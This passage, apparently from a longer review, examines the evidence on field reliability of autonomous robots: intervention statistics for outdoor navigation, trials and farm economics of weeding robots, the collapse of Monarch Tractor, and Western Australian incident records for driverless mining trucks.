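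Robots need fewer interventions on easier routes. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes six outdoor runs over three days in December, each more than an hour long. The robot finished all six, and people intervened twice, or less than once every three hours. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026), a legged robot on Mount Etna walked into a crater and out again without help. On another of its three missions, it needed four interventions at places where the planned path lay several metres from the real trail.

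These trials lasted hours or days. For *ALFRED*, Johnson, Quail and colleagues (2026) surveyed a forest near Edinburgh every month from June 2025 to May 2026 and never missed a scheduled collection. That is good evidence that a small team can keep a robot in service for a year. However, a person steered throughout and the recordings total 32 hours over 29 days, so it doesn't show that the robot could operate autonomously for a year. ANYbotics' *Long-term Outdoor ANYmal Trials Ensures Reliable Autonomous Performance* comes closer to showing this, with a robot making its rounds at a Zurich substation 365 days a year, but the company gives no count of hours, failures or interventions.

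In the recent outdoor logs, robots went tens or hundreds of metres between interventions on rough ground and a few hours on an easier course. None of these logs covers months of unattended outdoor work with a published intervention count. We also can't measure progress since the 2000s by comparing these results with the older figures of 6 to 20 hours between failures, because most of the older failures were breakdowns, while most of the recent interventions are help with navigation.

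### How many clean hours are enough

A team whose robot has not failed at all still can't claim a failure rate of zero. Suppose failures strike at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of getting through $n$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% standard, set this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

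After $n$ hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as $3/n$ per hour, so the run supports a claim of only $n/3$ hours between failures. Showing 1,000 hours between failures takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or about 4,700 hours if one failure occurs. A run of 280 failure-free hours, or seven working weeks, supports a claim of only 93 hours.

The test-hall robot worked 13 hours in 49 days. At that pace, 3,000 hours would take 31 years. The rule also applies to tasks. If each of the 29 days in the Edinburgh survey counts as one collection, the chance of missing a collection could still be about 10%.

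For systems that must almost never fail, such as driverless cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats an older conclusion that demonstrating reliability through failure-free running alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. Bayesian statistics can combine the test results with prior evidence about the design, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows that strong prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. But the reduction is justified only if that confidence is, and confidence based on summer tests may be misplaced in winter. The same work warns that reliability can get worse after an update, so each software version needs some road testing of its own. Research teams often change their software every few weeks, and few will ever run 3,000 hours on one version.

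### When failures come in bursts

The $3/n$ rule assumes that failures are independent, but Staniaszek and colleagues noticed that theirs tended to cluster, probably because one faulty setting or component caused several in a row. Suppose failures come in bursts of $c$ on average. A clean run then limits only the rate of bursts, to $3/n$, and the failure rate could be as high as

$$\lambda = \frac{3c}{n}.$$

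With bursts of five, 280 clean hours support a claim of 19 hours between failures instead of 93.

Mattamala and colleagues describe their interventions as following a Poisson distribution, which is what random events at a constant rate would produce. But they also say the operator intervened often in some parts of the missions and hardly at all in others. The four Swiss missions had seven, zero, zero and one interventions. Across all 16 missions, the counts vary about 1.8 times as much as a constant rate per metre would predict, so the forest interventions probably cluster too.

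When failures cluster by day, the number of days matters more than the number of runs. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports 79 runs on four days. The team stopped testing after ten runs on the second day and left that day out of its main analysis, though it summarizes the failures in an appendix. The excluded day accounts for only 13% of the runs, but it is one of just four days and may be the most informative.

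Seasons cause the same problem on a larger scale, since a year's log covers only one winter, however many hours it contains. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* proposes a version of mean time to failure in which the failure rate depends on operating conditions, so winter would have its own rate.

Suppose each winter is one trial, and $p$ is the chance that a winter brings a serious failure. After $w$ winters without one, the highest plausible value of $p$, at 95% confidence, satisfies $(1-p)^w = 0.05$. That value is 95% after one clean winter and 45% after five. It would take 29 clean winters to show that $p$ is no more than about 10%. These limits are too pessimistic if engineers understand how snow causes failures and can test those mechanisms directly, but a year's log can't provide that understanding by itself.

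Adding robots at one site produces more robot hours, but not more varied weather. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run with 96 robots, of which 65 were active at a time on average. At that rate, a fleet would collect 3,000 robot hours in about two days. If it worked outdoors at one site, those hours would cover only two days of weather. Spreading the robots over several climates would expose them to a much wider range of conditions.

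### Sorting failures by cause

An average also doesn't show why robots fail. In an outdoor test of several robots in a simulated lunar mission, *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that the robots spent 52% of the time not contributing to the mission, but none of this idle time is evidence of poor navigation. One robot was idle for 32% of the mission because of software and network faults, and another had dropped out earlier with water damage. Excluding a third robot, whose state the team had labelled wrongly, the total falls to 38%.

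*What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, analyses the largest log of this kind, which covers 445 dives and about 5,400 hours of operation by Sentry, a deep-sea robot. About 43% of dives had at least one departure from the plan, but only 5% ended in an aborted mission. On average, there was one dive with a departure for every 28 hours of operation and one aborted dive for every 225. Hardware was the most common cause but accounted for less than half of the total, and software, the environment and human error each made up a material share. Two language models did the initial sorting from written dive reports. Their categorizations matched fully in 68% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by hand, so the exact shares depend partly on judgement.

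Such categories do not answer the question of distribution shift, because a changed condition can trigger any kind of fault. In the test hall, a software bug appeared when the hardware got hot. As Boxan and colleagues note, developers may never have stated the assumption that such a change violates. A better question is whether the failure would have happened under the conditions of the original tests. If $\lambda_P$ is the failure rate in those conditions and $\lambda_Q$ the rate in use, the share of failures due to the shift is

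$$\frac{\lambda_Q - \lambda_P}{\lambda_Q}.$$

Mattamala and colleagues' robot needed help every 83 m in a leafless English oak wood in February and every 33 m in dense undergrowth in June. At the February rate, it would have needed 60% fewer interventions in June, but the team had also changed the forest, the walking controller and the radio network, so the difference can't be attributed to the season. The 2021 Quebec trial is a cleaner comparison, but its three localization failures all happened on one snowy day and may not be independent.

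We have only the developers' descriptions of most logs. Ordinary engineering faults ended nearly all the long indoor runs. Of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of other faults, such as problems with USB drivers, power cables and networks, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. Even in the Edinburgh forest, the recorded faults included overheating cameras and a broken sensor mount.

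Outdoors, the ground and the robot's perception of it cause more of the problems. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) lists eight interventions on one long run. Five came from wheels slipping on wet ground. This is a clear case of shift, since the developers suggest adding wet conditions to their training data. Two came from small trees in the sensors' blind spots and one from a planner that cut corners between trees, all of which could also have happened in dry conditions. Similarly, 14 of the bicycle robot's 67 analysed runs failed because it hit roots, thin trunks and other narrow obstacles that its terrain map was too coarse to show.

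Distribution shift therefore probably explains a minority of complete breakdowns and a larger share of outdoor interventions, though the evidence is too thin to give a percentage. The logs also miss some of its effects, because people keep robots away from conditions they can't handle. In June 2024, Mattamala and colleagues could not return to the plot they had used the previous October because undergrowth about a metre high blocked the way. They chose another plot near a road, so their log contains no interventions from the overgrown one. Johnson and colleagues had a person steer so that the survey would not depend on SLAM working in a changing forest. We can't tell from their perfect attendance record whether SLAM would have worked there.

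## Farm robots in commercial and working use

Most intervention logs come from the teams that built or programmed the robots. A grower who buys a weeding robot also needs to know how many weeds it kills, how many crop plants it kills with them, and how many hours someone has to spend supervising it. Independent researchers have measured how many weeds and crop plants the robots kill, but mostly on research stations with trained staff. There is less evidence from growers, and some of the best-known reports are about a company whose dealers sued it.

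### Seven weeding systems on German plots

*A comparison of seven innovative robotic weeding systems and reference herbicide strategies*, by Gerhards, Risser and colleagues, reports three trials in sugar beet and two in oilseed rape, run at two research stations in south-western Germany in 2021 and 2022. Some of the systems were driverless robots, while others were tractor-mounted hoes with a human driver and software guiding the blades. Each treatment had four plots per trial, alongside untreated plots and plots sprayed conventionally with herbicide.

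The score for weed control compares the weeds per square metre in treated plots, $w_t$, with those in untreated plots, $w_u$:

$$\text{weed control} = 100\left(1 - \frac{w_t}{w_u}\right).$$

If untreated ground has 50 weeds per square metre and treated ground has 5, weed control is 90%. The same formula applied to counts of crop plants gives crop loss.

| System | How it finds the crop | Weed control | Crop loss |
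|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicide over the whole plot, average | – | 83% | 2% |
| KULT-Vision, tractor-mounted, hoes between rows only | camera finds the rows | 80% | 3% |
| KULTi-Select, tractor-mounted | camera recognizes species | 94% | 0% |
| Farming Revolution W4, driverless | camera recognizes species | 93% | 40% |
| FarmDroid FD20, driverless, in sugar beet | recorded seed positions | 94% | 1% |
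| FarmDroid FD20, driverless, in oilseed rape | recorded seed positions | 90% | 31% or 40% |

The machines that hoe within the rows as well as between them controlled weeds at least as well as the average herbicide treatment, but their crop losses differed. The W4 removed two in every five beets, and Gerhards and colleagues suspect that its neural network mistook young beets for weeds. The timing may have made this worse, because the robot made its first pass two days after a three-day frost that cut the stand from 10 beets per square metre to 5.6. If its training images showed mostly healthy seedlings, frost-damaged ones would have been a distribution shift, although the trial can't confirm this. KULTi-Select also recognizes plants by camera and removed no beets, but it worked in a different field in a different year.

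The FD20's loss in rape is harder to determine because the paper gives three figures. The results section gives 31%, the summary table a maximum of 40%, and the discussion 21%, which is probably the average of 40% in rape and 1% in beet. The abstract omits this loss and says that losses were below 5% in all but two treatments, neither of them the FD20. A rape grower who read only the abstract would think the robot was safe for that crop.

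The weed scores are also less precise than they look, because Gerhards and colleagues counted weeds in four 0.1 m² frames per plot, or 1.6 m² per treatment. A density of two weeds per square metre therefore represents about three counted weeds. They acknowledge that larger frames would have distinguished the treatments better.

### Weeding from a map of the seeds

The FD20 sows the field itself and records where it puts each seed, so it does not have to recognize a beet. It depends on *real-time kinematic* (RTK) satellite positioning. A receiver at a known, fixed point measures the errors in the satellite signals and sends corrections to the robot. These reduce the robot's position error from metres to a centimetre or two. When the robot returns to weed, hoes run between the rows. Within each row, knives swing in between the recorded seed positions and swing out before the next one.

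Weeding from stored crop positions avoids most of the shifts that cause problems for a camera. Low sun, a new weed species and a later growth stage do not change those positions. The robot can even weed before the crop is visible. Potatoes that sprout from last year's harvest are not on the map, so the knives cut them like any other weed unless they are right beside a beet.

The method assumes that the plant is where the robot recorded the seed and that the knife is where the robot calculates it to be. Gerhards and colleagues list displaced seeds, imprecise guidance and burial under loose soil among the ways hoeing can destroy crop plants, but they do not establish which of these caused the loss in oilseed rape.

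A simple model shows how sharply the damage can rise. Suppose the robot leaves a gap of $g$ on either side of each seed, and the combined error of seed and knife along the row follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of hitting a given plant on one pass is then

$$P = 2\left[1 - \Phi(g/\sigma)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the German trials, the robot left a circle 3 cm across, so $g$ was 1.5 cm. With $\sigma$ at half a centimetre, the knife would hit 0.3% of plants per pass. At one centimetre it would hit 13%, and four passes with independent errors would remove 44% of the crop. An extra half-centimetre of error is enough to turn a good weeder into a destructive one.

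Wet soil can put a robot's tools out of position. If the satellite antenna is 1.5 m above the ground and one wheel sinks into a rut, a sideways tilt of one degree moves the tools 2.6 cm relative to the antenna, unless the software corrects for it. A stone under a wheel has the same effect, and a stone in the row can push a seed aside at sowing or deflect a knife later. Rain after weeding can also affect the result. Gerhards and colleagues note that mechanical weeding needs ideal conditions to work well, whereas herbicides work in a wide range of soil and weather conditions. Their plots got no rain in the three days after treatment, except after one pass in oilseed rape.

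An undetected position error is worse than losing the satellite corrections, which returns the error to metres and forces the robot to stop. If someone knocks the fixed receiver 5 cm out of place between sowing and weeding, every stored position is off by 5 cm. A robot that weeds only from its map cannot detect that it is cutting beets. Boxan and colleagues would call this a brittle failure, meaning one that comes without warning.

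### The same robot on Finnish clay

Leaving a wider unweeded gap around each plant protects the crop but spares more weeds. *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8* (2024) tested the FD20 on a two-hectare research field of sugar beet in Finland in 2023. The robot weeded seven times between mid-May and mid-July, leaving a gap of 4 cm before each beet and 5 cm after it. The researchers photographed the field with a drone on 27 June and 5 July, before the last weeding, and counted the plants with an image-recognition program.

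The robot's part of the field had 4.3 weeds per square metre, about half as many as untreated ground and three times as many as the sprayed part, which had 1.4. In the German trial, the same model of robot had removed 94% of weeds from the same crop.

The unhoed gap around each beet probably explains much of the difference. Both teams sowed a beet every 18 cm, so a 3 cm circle leaves a sixth of the row unhoed, while a total gap of 9 cm leaves half. Most of the surviving weeds in Finland stood close to the beets, where they do the most harm. With their neighbours gone, they also grew fast, roughly tripling the area they covered between 27 June and 5 July, though their number hardly changed. Over the same days, the beets' leaf area doubled, but it tripled in the sprayed part. The trial did not measure the effect on yield.

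Soil, weeds and counting methods also differed between the countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gap. The image program was less reliable for weeds than for beets, and people had to mark the weeds in the untreated part by hand because the plants had grown into each other. But the Finnish count covers a whole field instead of a few frames, and it shows how uneven the result was, with between 1 and 11 weeds in most square metres of the robot's area. Any figure for this robot's weed control should be reported with the width of the gap.

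### Three plots, three results

A Dutch test found large differences in weed removal over much shorter distances. Future Farming's *Test* (2022) reports that a Wageningen University researcher tested two prototype weeding robots on light clay soil, each on three marked plots of a crop its maker chose. Ekobot's robot removed 30.8% to 64.5% of the weeds from its onion plots, and Odd.Bot's removed 33.3% to 81.4% from its carrot plots. Neither damaged the crop.

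The makers had set up their own machines beforehand, so inexperienced operators can't explain the spread, and weather and season can't explain much of it. The researcher had the impression that the size of the weeds mattered, and both robots had trouble with one reddish species. Odd.Bot's average of 64.2% implies that its third plot scored about 78%, so it did well on two plots and badly on one. A buyer who saw a demonstration on either good plot would have expected more than twice the score the robot got on the bad one.

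The organizers had planned to use plastic weeds so that every plot would be alike, but they dropped the idea because Odd.Bot's cameras, which the company had trained on particular weeds in carrots, could not detect plastic ones. Standardizing the test would have introduced another distribution shift. The test covered a single pass. The researcher counted a weed as removed if nothing was visible above ground, and did not check for regrowth in the following weeks.

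### What supervision costs a farm

None of these trials measured how much work a robot creates for its owner. Maritan, Spykman and colleagues (2025), in *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding*, estimated this with a mathematical model of a typical 37-hectare farm in Bavaria. The model finds the most profitable plan for the whole farm, given the hours people and machines have available. The study, led from Harper Adams University in England, compared the FD20 with herbicides on a conventional farm and with tractor hoeing plus hand weeding on an organic one.

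| Person-days per hectare of sugar beet | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional farm, family labour | 0.45–0.47 | 2.22–2.46 |
| Organic farm, family labour | 0.79–0.84 | 3.26–3.63 |
| Organic farm, hired hand weeding | 18 | 2.7 |

With the robot, the family on the conventional farm spent about 17 days a year working on the beet, roughly five times as many as without it. Someone has to supervise the robot, deal with its stoppages and move it between fields on a trailer, and eight slow weeding passes replace two quick rounds of spraying. On the organic farm, the robot saved about 15 days of hired labour per hectare and added less than three days of family labour. This moved work from seasonal labourers to skilled people, usually the farmer. Maritan and colleagues point out that some farmers may prefer this to recruiting and managing a weeding crew.

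Earnings followed the same pattern. After all costs except the family's own labour and land, the organic farm earned an average of €10,373 a year with the robot and €7,577 without it. The conventional farm earned €8,663 with herbicides and lost €2,750 with the robot. The robot also made the organic farm more robust to a labour shortage. When two seasonal workers were available instead of four, the farm's gross return held up with the robot but fell by up to 70% without it.

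These results depend on the inputs. The model takes the hours of hand weeding saved from earlier Bavarian studies. Maritan and colleagues assumed that the robot would last ten years, because nobody has reliable data on how long such machines survive in the field. When Gerhards and colleagues costed their trials, they assumed, more optimistically, that one person could look after five robots at once. Even so, weeding with the driverless robots cost €733 to €804 per hectare, about twice as much as spraying. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the FD20 covers 0.42 hectares an hour, and a machine 2.7 m wide travelling at 1 km/h can cover at most 0.27.

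The low speed also makes the farm more exposed to bad weather. At 0.7 km/h, the speed in the German trials, one pass over nine hectares takes about 48 hours. The 13 passes recommended for organic beet would take 34 days of 18 hours each, not counting turning or transport, so two weeks lost to rain in May are hard to make up. The robot also sows slowly. In the model, the organic farm with many small fields sowed 3.3 of its 8 hectares of beet late when it used the robot, compared with 0.9 of 7.4 hectares without it, and late-sown beet yields about 10% less.

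Of these machines, the FD20 comes closest to a documented success at scale. Maritan and colleagues describe it as widely used in Europe. It works only in fine-seeded crops that it has sown itself, at no more than about 1 km/h, with satellite corrections, on ground fit for hoeing. A person must move it between fields and supervise it, though EU rules now allow remote supervision. Its wide use is good evidence that farmers find it worth buying, but doesn't show how often it fails. Maritan and colleagues suggest also using it in winter crops to spread its cost, and cite the German trials as an example. The winter crop in those trials was rape, and the FD20 destroyed about a third of the plants.

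### Monarch Tractor

Monarch Tractor, a Californian company founded in 2018, took nearly the opposite approach and sold an electric "driver-optional" tractor for many kinds of work on many kinds of farm. It raised more than $240 million but had closed by spring 2026.

Pleasanton Weekly (2026) summarizes the complaints of three dealers that sued Monarch. Burks Tractor in Idaho, which had bought ten tractors for more than $750,000, alleges that after several failed attempts to make them work autonomously, Monarch's sales staff admitted that the autonomy was limited and did not function indoors. According to Farm Equipment (2025), Burks also says that Monarch had presented the tractors as fully autonomous anywhere and at any time. Two dealers in Washington State filed similar suits in December 2025. One, Burrows Tractor, said that more than two years after it signed up to sell the tractors,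 they still could not operate autonomously as promised.

Monarch denied the allegations in all three cases. Its lawyers then withdrew because the company had stopped paying them. The Idaho court's schedule ran to late September 2026, and no ruling on the merits has been found since. A settlement, or a judgment against a company that no longer defends itself, would not show whether the tractors worked.

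At least one grower's account supports the dealers. Patrick O'Connor, who runs an organic vineyard in California, told reporters that the tractor veered off straight paths and damaged vines, according to the Miami Herald. Farm Equipment's *Monarch Tractor Shuts the Doors* reports that O'Connor had been testing the tractor for three years and found that its automatic row following was a failure.

Praveen Penmetsa, Monarch's co-founder and chief executive, disputes that the technology failed. In AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’*, Penmetsa blames the business model, saying that building whole tractors took more capital than investors would provide after 2023, new tariffs made the hardware unprofitable, and the company switched to licensing its software too late. Penmetsa says customers used more than 500 machines for over 130,000 hours, and cites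 pushing feed towards dairy cows as a driverless job that worked and paid for itself.

The hours are weaker evidence than they seem. They average about 260 per machine, and because a person could also drive the tractor manually, they don't show how much of the work was autonomous or how often someone had to step in. The sale of the technology is not strong evidence either. Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch* identifies the buyer from unnamed sources, and a manufacturer may buy a promising system to finish developing it.

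But Penmetsa also concedes that each kind of farm had its own operating conditions and took a huge effort to automate, that even dairy farms differ by region, and that it would have been better to take on one kind at a time. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to in the lawsuits. A tractor that can push feed along the same route every day may still be unable to follow a row of vines on a slope. The Burks complaint about indoor work is harder to reconcile with success in dairies, where feed pushing is often done under a roof, unless the software improved later or worked only at sites that Monarch had prepared. If the company had to adapt its software to each kind of site, the business model and the technology failed partly for the same reason, because every new type of customer brought a new distribution shift and more engineering costs.

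Penmetsa acknowledges that support for some customers suffered as money ran short. Support can matter as much as software for a machine that works outdoors. Monarch's tractors, for example, could detect when dirt was blocking a camera, but a person still had to clean it.

### What it took to keep ALFRED running

The year of monthly surveys near Edinburgh gives a fuller record of such upkeep. Johnson and colleagues designed the robot, ALFRED, to monitor crops. It has a wheeled base, an arm, two lidars and several cameras. They had no access to farmland, so they surveyed a forest instead. Before the surveys ended, they rebuilt the robot as ALFRED 2.0, which drives itself along crop rows. They tested it in a field with artificial plants.

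An earlier prototype never got outdoors. Its electronics sat in a 3D-printed plastic cage, and several parts of the cage broke during assembly. The team replaced the cage with a frame of aluminium struts, and no structural part of the frame has failed in two years.

During the survey year, the faults were mundane:

| What went wrong | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Cameras overheated in August because their printed housings blocked the air | redesigned the housings with vents |
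| The mount for the arm's sensors broke | fitted a new one the next day |
| One of two batteries wore out around December | bought a replacement and a portable generator |
| A loose connector cut power to ALFRED 2.0's network equipment | fitted a threaded connector |

The battery caused the most disruption. Its charge eventually lasted only about half an hour, enough for roughly five of the 33 runs in a full survey, so a survey that had taken one day took three. This happened in winter, when few days were dry and calm enough to work, and a team with a tighter schedule would have missed a month.

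Switching between the two versions of the robot took about six hours each time. It also created a risk of loading the wrong model, because the control software relies on a model of the robot's shape, weight and sensor positions. With the wrong version's model, the robot still runs but behaves incorrectly, which can be dangerous. A repair or upgrade can therefore introduce a distribution shift even when the surroundings stay the same.

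ALFRED was resilient mainly because its builders were there to repair it, with a workshop, spare parts and detailed knowledge of the machine. Few farmers have all of these in the weeding season. The robot also worked in a narrower range of conditions than a full year outdoors suggests. The manual for its wheeled base warns against use in rain or snow, so the team did not attempt surveys in wet conditions.

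## Incident records of driverless trucks in mines

ALFRED's builders kept it indoors when it rained, and mining companies follow a similar policy with driverless haul trucks, which can weigh 400 tonnes. These trucks began commercial work in open-pit mines in Chile and Australia in 2008. Western Australia's safety regulator has published short accounts of what went wrong with some of them.

Mines worldwide had 5,684 autonomous trucks in July 2026, including some that are ready for driverless work but still have drivers, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). The total a year earlier was 3,832, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). Nearly all the growth was in China, which had 3,843 of the trucks in July 2026. The total for the rest of the world rose from 1,742 to 1,841.

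The incident records below come from Australia, the only country where Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found detailed accounts in their international search for *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*. Australia had 1,024 driverless mining trucks in July 2025, according to Mining Technology. About two-thirds of the world's fleet operates in another country, which these records don't cover.

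### How the trucks drive

A driverless truck gets its position from satellites and follows a lane stored in a digital model of the mine. A central program keeps other driverless trucks off a stretch of road ahead of it. People in a control room assign the work and can change the lanes. The truck brakes for obstacles that its lidar and radar detect. If it loses the wireless network, it stops.

Manned vehicles in the same area as driverless trucks carry a screen that shows the trucks' intended paths and equipment that broadcasts the manned vehicle's position. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort.

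The trucks detect objects but have little ability to identify them. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) report in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* that the trucks could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle. Workers at the site compensate for this. They maintain the roads, and the remaining human jobs listed by Pascoe (2023) include building the digital model, clearing objects that the trucks have detected and calling trucks in to be loaded.

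Other mining robots rely on the site in the same way. *Blast Hole Seeking and Dipping* (2025) describes a robot that inspects holes drilled for explosives. It drives to the recorded position of each hole without making a map, since the blast will soon destroy the ground. It then treats any large object in a 6 m corridor ahead as the heap of drill waste around the hole, which works because the developers can assume that nothing else is standing there.

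### Fifty-three summaries

In *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) reviewed the regulator's 53 summaries of incidents with driverless haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In the largest group, 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered the stretch of road assigned to a truck. Seven of these ended in a collision. In ten cases, a truck lost traction on a road wet from rain or watering. Mechanical or electrical failures caused another ten.

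The screens in the manned vehicles did not always help. In December 2014, a driver looking at a screen mounted between the front seats stopped about 4 m from a truck. In March 2016, the driver of a water cart (a tanker that wets the roads to keep dust down) saw a truck on the screen and judged there was enough room. The truck braked, its wheels locked, and the two vehicles collided.

In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 m from a truck that had stopped for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and point out that the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could kill someone. People who work beside these trucks through a long dry season learn to expect them to stop reliably, but the trucks do not stop as reliably on a wet road. The state regulator, now called WorkSafe WA, still lists poor compliance with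 the rules for entering autonomous areas among its concerns.

### Nine seconds on a wet ramp

One summary gives enough detail to reconstruct a truck's slide in July 2017. The truck was empty and traveling at 47 km/h down a curved ramp with a 7-degree slope.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The rear wheels lost traction and the truck began medium braking |
| 0–5 s | It slowed to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane |
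| 5 s | It left its programmed path, which triggered the hardest braking |
| 5–9 s | It slid to the left and came to rest against a windrow, a bank of earth beside the road |

In the first five seconds, the truck lost 38 km/h, an average deceleration of 2.1 m/s². It braked hardest over the next four seconds but lost only the last 9 km/h, an average of 0.6 m/s². These are rough figures from a short summary. If the truck measured its speed from its wheels, it was probably moving faster than 9 km/h after the first five seconds, because a skidding wheel turns more slowly than the truck's actual speed would require.

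A tyre grips best when it turns slightly slower than the ground passes beneath it. Harder braking locks the wheel, and the rubber then slides over the wet surface with less grip. On a downhill slope of angle $\theta$, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the grip to the force pressing the tyre onto the road. For this ramp and speed, $s$ is 18 m with $\mu$ at 0.6, a plausible value for a dry road. It is 49 m at 0.3 and 113 m at 0.2. If locking the wheels on wet clay reduces $\mu$ from 0.3 to 0.2, braking harder more than doubles the slide. Below about 0.12, the truck won't stop on the slope at all unless it hits something.

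A locked wheel also can't steer, so on a bend the truck carries on in roughly the direction it was already moving. (On deep loose gravel, locked wheels may stop a truck sooner by ploughing into the surface, but they still can't steer it.)

Engineers who analysed the truck's data concluded that it had operated as designed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues comment that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response. Braking hard when a truck leaves its lane is sensible on a dry road, where there is enough grip.

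An earlier case shows the same problem more clearly. In February 2016, a 400-tonne truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, corrected itself and stayed in the lane for about 45 m. When it strayed again, a stop command made it brake heavily, and it slid another 20 m before stopping about 4 m outside the lane. This is an example of the closed-loop problem, because the response to an error made the error larger. In May 2018, another truck slid from a wet patch onto a dry one, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

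Rain can make trucks slide out of their lanes, and Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks also slid after braking because they had suddenly detected an object or lost their network connection.

### The collision at Jimblebar

BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine went fully driverless in November 2017. On 16 March 2019, heavy rain fell on the site, and an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h at impact and the loaded one at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

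BHP had a procedure for slowing the trucks in such weather but had not applied it, because the rain arrived so suddenly. This account comes from the regulator's statement, reported in the mine-safety magazine AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. The state's 2015 code of practice gave no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather, according to Mining Technology.

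The regulator asked what interim controls the mine had introduced and issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls until the investigation was finished. It also began sharing the lessons with other authorities and mining groups. The press accounts don't describe the interim controls, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have prevented the incident. In February 2020, eleven months later, a driverless truck in Western Australia ran into the back of another on a ramp after rain. The summary doesn't name the mine, but the problem evidently persisted in the state.

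### A junction that existed only in the software

An earlier collision at Jimblebar, in August 2014, was unrelated to the weather. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes how, on a night shift, a control-room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The control system included the turning loop, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or told the other drivers about it.

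A water cart was coming the other way. Its screen could show the truck's path, but the cart's driver did not realize in time that the truck was about to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, too late to stop. The cart's driver received minor injuries.

At Jimblebar, the map and the ground stopped matching because the control room changed the map, whereas the robot's map in the Quebec forest went out of date because the ground changed. Western Australian mines later introduced software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, which lets a truck slow down earlier.

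Pascoe and colleagues also describe the opposite mismatch. If nobody has surveyed a new windrow into the digital model, a truck reversing to dump its load may correctly detect the bank and stop. A technician who checks the model sees nothing there, trusts it over the truck's sensors and overrides the stop, and the truck reverses over the bank.

### What happens when the connection returns

A truck that stops when it loses its connection can still be dangerous when it starts again. In December 2019, two trucks stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two operators went out to drive them away. WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* explains that the trucks had stopped because manned vehicles nearby had lost their connection and the system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. Everyone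 had believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection.

Staff then deactivated the affected vehicles one by one. When they switched off the last one, the protective zone disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and resumed their previous task. One operator climbed into the cab of one truck and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its connection dropped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked one. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree and think some kind of communications error occurred. Australia's Mining Monthly reports a similar case at a Queensland coal mine, where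 an excavator operator had left the cab during an outage. The connection came back while the operator was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator.

These trucks were resilient as Boxan and colleagues define the term, since they resumed work by themselves after a disruption. This made them more dangerous to people who had assumed that a stopped truck would not start moving again.

### Why one study supports two very different safety claims

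Pascoe and colleagues reviewed 998 haul-truck incidents at one mine, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. The data cover the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was replacing drivers with software, so they end before the 2019 collision. Manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about 10% fewer. Yet Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing a fall of more than 90%.

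The smaller difference is between the two kinds of truck over the whole period. The larger one is between the first and last years for the whole mine, with both kinds of truck counted together:

| Financial year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million truck hours | 589 | 858 | 724 | 540 | 51 |

Almost the entire fall came in the last year. From 2014 to 2017, the rate dropped by only 8%.

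The yearly rates also don't fit the averages. Pascoe and colleagues give an overall average of 921 incidents per million hours, but an average can't be higher than the highest yearly rate, which was 858. The yearly rates must be based on a different count of hours or incidents, or contain an error.

The 2018 rate of 51 incidents per million truck hours is the most doubtful figure. The averages imply about 1.08 million truck hours in total. Even if the trucks had run all of those hours in 2018, a rate of 51 would mean only 55 incidents that year. But the driverless trucks had 432 incidents over the period, and according to the paper, the new kinds of incident became more common every year. Without the underlying hours, the 90% fall is poor evidence of how much safer the driverless trucks were.

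The types of incident are more informative. The published averages imply about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless hours, which give these rates:

| Incidents per million truck hours | Manned | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| All | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 233 | 6 |
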